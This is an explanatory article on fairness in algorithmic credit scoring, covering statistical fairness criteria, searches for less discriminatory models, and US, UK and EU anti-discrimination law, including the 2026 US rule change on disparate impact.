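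Blattner and Nelson also tested whether the difference in AUC arises because minority borrowers use payday lenders that don't report to the main credit bureaus. Adding payday loan records to their models did not narrow the difference, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

### Equality of opportunity

If the lender's defence is that it refuses people who would default, one way to test it is to look only at people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that such people should have the same chance of approval in every group:

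P(+|repays, A) = P(+|repays, B)

Suppose that 800 people in group A and 600 in group B would repay, and that the lender in the loan example makes these decisions:

| Group | Would repay | Approved | Would default | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 620 | 200 | 30 |
| B | 600 | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The lender approves 620 of the 800 applicants in group A who would repay (77.5%) and 380 of the 600 in group B (63.3%). The 25-point approval gap shrinks to 14.2 points among these applicants. Different default rates can't explain the 14.2 points, because nobody in this comparison would default.

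A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. In the table, these are 15% and 5%.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much such rules would cost a lender. They assumed that a loan breaks even at a repayment rate of 82%. Their benchmark was the highest profit a lender could make if it could choose any cut-off for each racial group.

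| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity cost much less than equal approval rates, but it still had a cost and required a different cut-off for each race. Equalised odds cost more, partly because the scores were less predictive for some groups. To equalise both true and false positive rates, a lender has to make worse use of the scores for the other groups.

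### Calibration and why the criteria conflict

A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score repay at the rate it predicts, whichever group they belong to. Some lenders rely on a looser version of this test. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how US lenders test for discrimination. A lawyer at one institution said the institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the existing difference between groups.

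Calibration is a weak test. A lender that gave everyone in group A a score of 80% and everyone in group B a score of 60% would be perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 70%, it would approve all of group A and none of group B, including the 600 people in group B who would repay.

Equality of opportunity and calibration both use repayment to justify a gap. Neither requires a decision about whether income or postcode is a legitimate feature, which avoids an argument about each one. But both favour the lender's position in the dispute about past injustice. If unfair pay leaves people in group B unable to repay, both criteria allow the lender to refuse them.

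The criteria pull apart when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose a calibrated score has only two values, 90% and 50%:

| Group | People scoring 90% | Of these, repay | People scoring 50% | Of these, repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 675 | 250 | 125 |
| B | 250 | 225 | 750 | 375 |

A lender that approves only people who score 90% will approve 675 of the 800 repayers in group A (84%) but 225 of the 600 in group B (38%). To equalise these rates, it would have to approve people from group B who score 50%, or refuse people from group A who score 90%.

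Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind. They asked for a calibrated score that also gives repayers the same average score in both groups, and defaulters the same average score in both groups. Let p be the share of a group that repays, y the average score of its repayers and x the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

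p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group A and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for group B, so x and y cannot both be the same in the two groups. The only exception is a perfect score, which gives every repayer 100% and every defaulter 0%.

Almost any lender will fail at least one of these criteria, so a failure does not show that a smaller gap was possible. Finding another model that predicts equally well with a smaller gap is more direct evidence.

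### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the lender could have used a second model with these results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from group A | 650 (65%) | 610 (61%) |
| Approved from group B | 400 (40%) | 440 (44%) |
| Approval gap | 25 points | 17 points |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 50 | 50 |

Each model approves 1,050 of the 2,000 applicants, and about 5% of those borrowers default. If the lender gains $100 from each repayer and loses $900 on each defaulter, its profit is the same either way:

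1,000 × $100 − 50 × $900 = $55,000

Accurate prediction therefore did not require 8 of the 25 points in the gap. It may not have required the other 17 either, since a third model might narrow the gap further. Lawyers call the second model a less discriminatory alternative, and a lender may have a legal duty to adopt one.

The 8 points can come from the explained part of the gap. For example, if a lender decides by income alone, income explains the whole gap, but a model that also counted rent payments might predict equally well and approve more of group B.

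The two models differ on 80 applicants. The first approves 40 from group A and refuses 40 from group B, and the second does the reverse. In each set of 40, 36 would repay and 4 would default. The lender has no financial reason to prefer either set, but its choice changes the approval gap by 8 points.

The second model would still not qualify as an alternative under some definitions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for whether an alternative exists, and requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group. The first model makes 210 mistakes in group A (180 refused repayers and 30 approved defaulters) and 240 in group B. The second makes 242 and 208. Both make 450 in total, but the second model would fail the requirement because it is less accurate for group A.

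### Why equally good models exist

A lender can rarely identify one best model from past loans. The model may change if the lender draws a different sample of records, starts training from a different random number or swaps one feature for another. The new version often has about the same accuracy but makes different decisions about borderline applicants. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

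Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured the effect by retraining models thousands of times on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap between white people and others often varied by about 20 percentage points from one version to another, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5 points. But each model learned from a sample of only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation at real lenders, which may have millions.

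Two models can also make the same decisions using different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Someone who compared only accuracy and approval gaps would have no reason to prefer the second model, even though the first discriminates directly.

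### Searching for a smaller gap

The simplest way to search for a model with a smaller gap is to remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Most of the people Black and colleagues asked about their search methods said their firms mainly did this. This method can miss improvements that come from changing several features together. A few firms instead trained thousands of models and chose the one with the smallest gap among those that performed nearly as well as the original.

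*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents an exhaustive search over linear models, which add up weighted features. The program looks for the weights that minimise the gap between groups without refusing a larger share of repayers or approving a larger share of defaulters than the original model did. It can rule out whole ranges of weights at once, so it can sometimes prove that no linear model would do better. A lender could use such a proof in its defence, although a more complex model might still have a smaller gap.

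They tried the search on three public datasets, with two kinds of original model and three sets of market conditions. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, the original model's refusal rate was 13.9 percentage points higher for repayers with thin credit files than for other repayers. The search found a model that reduced this difference to 3.3 points and made slightly fewer mistakes of both kinds. Lenders sometimes use thin files in internal audits because they are more common in some protected groups, although a thin file is not itself a protected attribute.

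The improvement depended heavily on how large the gap was at the start. Another kind of model trained on the same FICO data started with a gap of only 1.4 points, so there was little to remove. In all 18 tests, the search reduced the gap in the data it used, and in 15 of them the improvement carried over to new data.

A lender that searches by retraining has to decide when to stop, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues calculate a limit on how much one more model is likely to help. They multiply the smallest gap found so far by an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat it. After t models, at 95% confidence, that upper limit is:

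1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

If the smallest gap so far is 17 points, the expected gain from one more model is at most:

After 101 models: 17 × 0.073 ≈ 1.2 points

After 1,001 models: 17 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.17 points

The lender can stop when this figure is too small to justify the cost of training another model. The calculation is cautious because it assumes any better model would have no gap. In the experiments, the true gain per model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. This rule covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a lender that stops may still find improvements by collecting different data.

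### What a search can and cannot show

Someone who knows how past loans turned out can always invent a rule that looks better than the lender's model. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those in the training records who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It makes no mistakes on the old records and has no gap among the later applicants, but it would bankrupt the lender. A fair comparison therefore needs data that neither model has used, and there may be none left by the time a case reaches court. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court would have to judge whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work for future applicants.

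They also examine the argument that accuracy makes a gap unavoidable. The argument holds for a perfect model. A lender that could foresee every outcome in the example would approve 800 people from group A and 600 from group B, a gap of 20 points. It would earn 1,400 × $100 = $140,000. The cheapest way to remove the gap would be to refuse 200 good borrowers from group A, which would reduce its profit to $120,000.

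But the actual lender earns only $55,000, far below the level where this trade-off begins. Laufer and colleagues show that the trade-off affects only models that are already extremely accurate, so few lenders could use it to justify a gap. Their proof does not show that a lender could find a model with no gap, because the ideal decisions require knowing in advance who will repay.

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method always solves it quickly. However, a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model that comes close, so the objection that the search is too hard is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

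In a simple test, researchers retrained models up to 100 times and kept the one with the smallest gap. On an income dataset, this reduced the gap on new data by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model and search. For one type, accuracy also improved. On a German dataset of 1,000 loans, the method did not significantly reduce the gap.

Gillis and colleagues had more success with the same German data. They reduced the difference between men and women in how often people who repay are refused a loan from 12.3 points to zero. However, they measured a different gap, and their search used only about 200 of the records, so luck may have contributed.

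Even a careful search can miss the best model. In the income data, the model that Laufer and colleagues selected had the smallest gap on new data in 30% to 73% of trials. Finding a better model among the models a lender rejected is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

### How close counts as equally good

Few alternatives match the original model exactly, so the result of a search depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three thresholds that firms use. Some firms accept a model within one or two percentage points of the original's performance. Some accept any model within the original's margin of statistical error, and others accept any model that beats the version they used before.

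Many of the firms that Black and colleagues heard about were much stricter. One outside adviser said that modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another described modellers who rejected a model with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.49 because the original model had 0.50. This statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below the cut-off.

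The second adviser pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it. If a lender treats a decline of that size as harmless when it comes from putting off retraining, it is hard to see why a smaller decline should rule out a fairer model. A lender could answer that the declines add up, but it would then need to show how much money the fairer model would cost it.

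Modellers often cannot see the results of the search because many lenders keep data on race from them. A separate team tests the model and may tell them to change it without explaining what to change. One institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out much of the hidden information. Business managers usually decide whether to adopt the alternative model.

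These accounts come from people who agreed to talk, many of whom the researchers found through their own contacts. They show how lenders make the choice, but not how large a gap lenders typically leave in place.

### Letting a model use data on sex

US lenders leave race and sex out of their models to comply with the law. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a major US fintech platform, points out that such models can still inadvertently favour certain groups. Sometimes a model that uses a protected attribute discriminates less.

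Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested this for non-mortgage loans, using a large public dataset from a global fintech lender. They simulated three kinds of law. One lets lenders collect applicants' sex and use it in the model, another lets them collect it but not use it as a feature, and the third forbids them to collect it. Ovchinnikov's summary of the research, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022), reports that collecting applicants' sex may reduce discrimination and increase profit. The study covers one lender and simulates the laws, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

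An invented example shows how using data on sex could both benefit a lender and narrow the gap in approval rates. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply with short work histories, and that 92% of the women and 84% of the men would repay. A model without data on sex gives them all an 88% chance of repaying, so a lender with a cut-off of 90% refuses them all. With a model that includes sex, the lender approves the women and gains customers who meet its cut-off. If women already had a lower approval rate overall, the gap also shrinks.

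The men in this example have the same files as the women, and the lender now refuses them because of their sex. The more accurate model has a smaller approval gap, but it discriminates directly.

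## Applying the legal tests

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a lender breaks the law if its model counts applicants' sex against them, even if this improves the model's predictions and narrows the approval gap. The law varies more on neutral rules that leave one group worse off. US credit regulations treated such rules much as British and European law does until July 2026, when the regulations changed. Two lawsuits seek to reverse the change, and other US laws still cover many loans.

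### The grounds a US lender may not use

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the Act to cover race, colour, religion, national origin, age, receipt of public assistance and the use of rights under consumer credit law. The Act applies to both consumer and business credit. It does not protect people from being refused for having too little income, but a lender may not refuse someone because their income comes from a public benefit.

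Regulation B, which implements the Act, treats age as a special case. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age (62 or older) against them. A lender using such a system may therefore lower a 24-year-old's score because of age, but not a 70-year-old's. A loan officer who decides without such a system may consider age only where it bears on a particular element of creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends.

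The score may not include any other prohibited ground as a variable. The Act therefore permits some statistical discrimination by age but forbids it by ethnicity or sex, however accurate it is.

Using a barred ground is disparate treatment even without hostility, so a lender that subtracts points from male applicants because men default more often is liable. Lenders rarely admit to using a barred ground, but courts can infer it from other evidence, such as a bank excusing late payments by white applicants but not by Black applicants with similar files.

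### The three steps of disparate impact

The US law of indirect discrimination grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court case about the high school diploma. The Court held that an employer could break the law with a requirement unrelated to the job, even if it meant no harm. In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board brought the idea into Regulation B as the "effects test". A claim has three steps, and the burden of proof moves back and forth:

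1. **Effect.** The applicant shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage.
2. **Business necessity.** The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant shows that another practice would meet the need about as well with less effect on the group.

Analysts often measure the effect by dividing one group's approval rate by the other's. In the loan example:

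40% / 65% ≈ 0.62

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The lender that decides by income alone has the same ratio, so the effect step cannot distinguish a lender that uses income from one that uses ethnicity.

The business necessity test can separate wanted from unwanted discrimination. The old commentary on Regulation B gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. It said the minimum would probably be lawful if the lender could show that income was related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. The lender would need evidence from its own loans, because under *Griggs* an employer could not simply assume that its requirement was useful.

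The last step concerns the two equally profitable models, the first with a gap of 25 points and the second with a gap of 17. An applicant who could prove that the second model was available would have had a good claim against a lender that kept the first. The second model's ratio is 44/61, or 0.72, which is still below 0.8. That would not have been a defense, because under the legal test the alternative has to serve the lender's purpose with less harm, but does not have to remove the disparity.

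### The rule of April 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is now responsible for most of Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral practice's effects do not make it illegal under the Act. The Act prohibits neutral criteria only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis.

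A lender that picks postcodes to keep out group B is therefore still liable, but one whose model selects them automatically is not, at least under this Act. Liability is less clear if staff later discover that the postcodes disadvantage group B and keep using them, since US courts distinguish knowing about a disadvantage from intending it, as the Supreme Court did in *Feeney*.

The word "advantaging" poses a problem for lenders that want to narrow their gaps between groups. A lender that starts counting rent payments for this purpose is probably safe if the payments predict repayment within both groups, since they are then hardly a proxy for group membership. The risk is greater if the lender adopts a feature that does little except identify group B. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep measuring the effects of their policies by group. The CFPB declined to include any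 such assurance in the rule, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the agency had no authority over the other laws involved.

### The argument over the wording of the Act

The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court read discrimination laws as covering disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading is consistent with the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" the listed traits, wording the CFPB takes to refer to a lender's reasons.

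The obvious difficulty is that the Court held that another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, includes disparate impact, even though it also forbids lenders to "discriminate" without mentioning effects. The CFPB replies that this section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. That exemption would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. The exceptions in the credit Act are different because they allow lenders to use a protected trait, such as age, openly.

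Critics of the new rule rely heavily on legislative history. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. A House report supported the same reading. Some supporters of the rule answer that these reports came two years after Congress chose the word "discriminate", but Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976, which weakens that answer. The CFPB's better reply is that Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports.

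The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that *Griggs* itself used the phrase "on the basis of" when discussing disparate impact. Other critics point out that the Act sets punitive damages partly by how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the provision could refer to degrees of intention, such as recklessness.

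Lower courts have not settled whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, with little analysis of the text, and two have assumed so without deciding. The critics have strong evidence of what the committees expected in 1976, but the Supreme Court now gives such evidence much less weight than it once did.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means, so a refused applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Applicants generally have five years to sue. A lender that stops testing its models today could therefore face claims about today's refusals after the courts have rejected that reading or a new administration has reversed it.

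### The FTC and the lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act against many lenders that are not banks, has also abandoned disparate-impact enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* dates the FTC's announcement to 7 August 2026. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the Act.

*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that the doctrine holds institutions responsible for differences that began elsewhere. In the loan example, this fairly describes the 15 points that go with income. But the business necessity step is meant for such cases, so the FTC also has to argue that the defence gives businesses little protection in practice. It supports this mainly with judges' opinions and commentary on employment and housing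 rather than evidence about lenders.

The FTC's more fundamental objection is that businesses can reliably avoid liability only by balancing outcomes by race, which it considers discriminatory in itself. A lender that approved extra members of group B because of their ethnicity would be doing this. The objection is harder to apply to a lender that chooses between two equally profitable models, neither of which uses ethnicity. But that lender does look at ethnic data when choosing, and the CFPB suggests that changing a policy because of such data can itself amount to acting because of race. Whether it does is a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has not yet answered for credit.

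Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations filed one in Washington, DC, on 27 May. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (NFHA, 2026) argues that the rule contradicts the Act and that the CFPB did not follow proper procedure. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

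The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Their suit challenges the same parts of the rule.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) describes a private dispute in which the Chamber urged the Fifth Circuit to hold that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The court upheld judgment for the defendants on 4 August, but according to the Chamber's summary, it ruled more narrowly that the trial judge had not abused their discretion.

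### Claims that survive in the United States

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, but it does not apply to credit cards, car loans or most personal and business loans. Its protected traits also differ, since they include disability and having children but not age or marital status.

*Inclusive Communities* limits these claims by requiring the applicant to identify a policy that caused the statistical gap. A group B applicant could point to a minimum income or a postcode rule, but could not rely on the 25-point gap alone.

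In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a procedure for disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, it proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (HUD, 2026). Removing them would leave courts and lenders without an official framework, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

State law can fill some of the remaining gaps. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of them clearly cover disparate impact. It singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. Fourteen state attorneys general said on 17 September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields (NFHA, 2026).

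In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company failed to test its models for such effects. A college's default rate may well help to predict repayment, but because the case settled, no court decided whether Earnest could have justified using it.

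### Credit programmes for disadvantaged groups

US law makes an exception to the ban on using protected attributes for special purpose credit programmes, which reserve loans for people who would otherwise struggle to get them. Before July 2026, a bank could limit such a programme to a particular ethnic group if its members would probably either not qualify under the bank's usual standards or get worse terms.

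For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. They may still use other protected traits, such as religion or age, but only on strict conditions. The lender must explain in a written plan why a programme that didn't use the trait would not work. It must also have evidence that, without the programme, the trait would keep each borrower from getting the credit. A lender that proved this about its own decisions would come close to admitting that its ordinary standards discriminate. NCLC concludes that the conditions make these programmes practically impossible.

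The new limits do not apply to programmes run by non-profit organisations or authorised by law. But in August 2026, seven federal agencies, including HUD and the Department of Justice, withdrew an earlier joint statement on special purpose credit programmes (*Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, 2026).

In the loan example, the bank can no longer set aside loans for low earners in group B, but it can still offer them to all low earners. If it approved another 90 low earners at random, about 60 would come from group B and 30 from group A, because group B has twice as many. The approval gap would fall from 25 points to 22. To close the gap this way, the bank would have to approve about 750 more low earners than it does now, almost as many as it now refuses.

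### British and European law

The UK's Equality Act 2010 bars direct discrimination by service providers, including lenders, and a lender generally cannot defend it by showing that the protected trait predicts default. Age is again an exception. A lender may use age to assess risk if the information is relevant and comes from a source the lender can reasonably rely on.

Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free. A man of 61 had to pay although his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, because pension age divided people of 61 exactly by sex. A credit model that used an equally exact stand-in for sex would probably also discriminate directly, whatever its designers intended. The new US rule would require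 proof of intention.

Most postcodes are not exact stand-ins for a protected characteristic, so their use falls under the law on indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants need not explain why a rule has this effect. In that case, ethnic minority and older civil servants passed a test less often, and nobody knew why. The ruling matters for complex models because even their developers may be unable to explain a gap between groups.

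The lender must then justify the rule. Avoiding defaults is very likely a legitimate aim, but the rule must be suited to that aim and go no further than reasonably necessary. The court weighs the benefit to the lender against the harm to the group. The lender bears the burden of justification throughout, unlike in the third step of the US test.

EU law uses a similar test. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria suspected widespread tampering in a mostly Roma district, so it mounted the meters there six or seven metres up, where residents could not easily read them. The EU's Court of Justice said the national court must consider whether the company could have prevented fraud in a less harmful way and, if not, whether the harm was still out of proportion. The shopkeeper who complained was not Roma, but she could still bring a claim because the policy affected her too. UK law has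 allowed similar claims since 2024, which might help the members of group A whom the postcode model refused for living in South.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal applied these ideas to credit scoring in 2018. A man had tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender scored him using statistics about people like him, without looking at his own income or payment history. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal found direct discrimination, even though the groups' average payment records did differ. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

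Newer EU laws add duties that apply even if no one complains. From 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 bars lenders from assessing creditworthiness with sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, or with data from social networks. It also lets applicants ask for a human to review an automated assessment. The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so providers must examine their data for bias. They may process sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions, which could help a lender find proxies. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

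### A formal account of lawful difference

Most statistical tests of fairness do not ask whether a difference between groups is lawful. Sargeant and Magnusson's *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) tries to supply the missing part, using UK law. It compares a model's estimates with people's true chances of the outcome, among those who share the same legitimate features. The model satisfies "conditional estimation parity" if its average error is the same for each group:

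Error = estimated chance of repaying − true chance of repaying

Suppose the lender's model makes these estimates for high earners:

| Group | True chance | Estimated chance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B | 92% | 88% | −4 points |

The estimates differ by 7 points. Three of those points reflect a real difference in risk, perhaps because high earners in group B have less in savings. The other 4 come from a model error that affects only group B. Conditional statistical parity would rule out any resulting gap in approvals among high earners. Sargeant and Magnusson's criterion rules out only the part caused by the error, which is closer to how a court would treat a lender that is entitled to assess risk.

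The criterion is limited because nobody observes an applicant's true chance of repaying, and because a small error does not make a model lawful. Even if the Finnish lender had estimated men's average risk perfectly, it would still have discriminated directly because it used sex as a factor.

### The loan example under three rules

Suppose that the invented lender offers unsecured personal loans, so that the Fair Housing Act does not apply, and that groups A and B are ethnic groups. State law aside, the likely results are:

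| What the lender does | US before July 2026 | US since July 2026 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers mark down group B | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Decides by income alone, with no workable alternative | Probably lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Keeps the model with a 25-point gap when an equally profitable one has a 17-point gap | Unlawful if the applicant proves the alternative | Lawful without an intended proxy | Probably unlawful |
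| Uses a postcode that a model selected and that predicts only by revealing ethnicity | Open to challenge | Lawful without intention | Probably unlawful |
| Picks postcodes to keep out group B | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The original lender belongs in the first row if loan officers caused its 10-point unexplained gap. If heavier debts explain the gap, the lender belongs in the second row because it applied neutral criteria, and the question is whether it can justify them.

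The 2026 change matters most in the third and fourth rows, where the lender has no wish to harm group B and could probably treat it better at little or no cost. The old rule gave such lenders a reason to look for alternatives, but the new one does not and may discourage some from looking.

### If whatever predicts is necessary

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst raised a serious doubt about the old US test. If a feature counts as necessary whenever it predicts default, then every feature in a competent credit model is necessary. Hardly any model would then count as indirectly discriminatory, because the law would forbid only those using features that don't predict default.

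This is wrong because business necessity does not settle a claim. The third step is to consider whether there are alternatives. A feature with predictive power is useful but may still be replaceable, as in the model with the 25-point gap.

The objection has more force when the alternative is slightly worse. Suppose a third model approves 590 people from group A and 460 from group B, a gap of 13 points. Of these 1,050 borrowers, 999 repay and 51 default:

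999 × $100 − 51 × $900 = $54,000

Reducing the gap by another 4 points would reduce the lender's profit by $1,000, or just under 2%. Under the old US rule, the lender could argue that the model with the smaller gap did not meet its need "as well". The regulation also included the word "reasonably", but there was no settled figure for how much profit lenders had to give up. If courts had accepted any loss as a defence, lenders could nearly always have kept the most accurate model.

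A British court could more easily rule against the lender. It could ask whether $1,000 justifies refusing another 20 people from group B, and British courts do not accept saving money alone as a sufficient aim. The lender might still win by showing that the extra defaults would harm borrowers or that the difference would grow over time. Judges could disagree about such a case, so the proportionality test makes it harder for lenders to know in advance what is lawful.

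The postcode that predicts only by revealing ethnicity is a harder case, because removing it may reduce accuracy and leave no equally profitable alternative. But if this kind of prediction counted as a business need, a lender could use addresses to take ethnicity into account, which the law forbids it to do directly. *CHEZ* suggests how a European court would resist this argument, since the Court of Justice did not accept a suspicion about a whole district as sufficient reason to treat everyone in it worse.

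Income is different because it predicts repayment among people of the same ethnicity, and no substitute may predict repayment as well. A lender that relies on income could pass all three steps of the old test, and the British test, while keeping most of the gap between ethnic groups.
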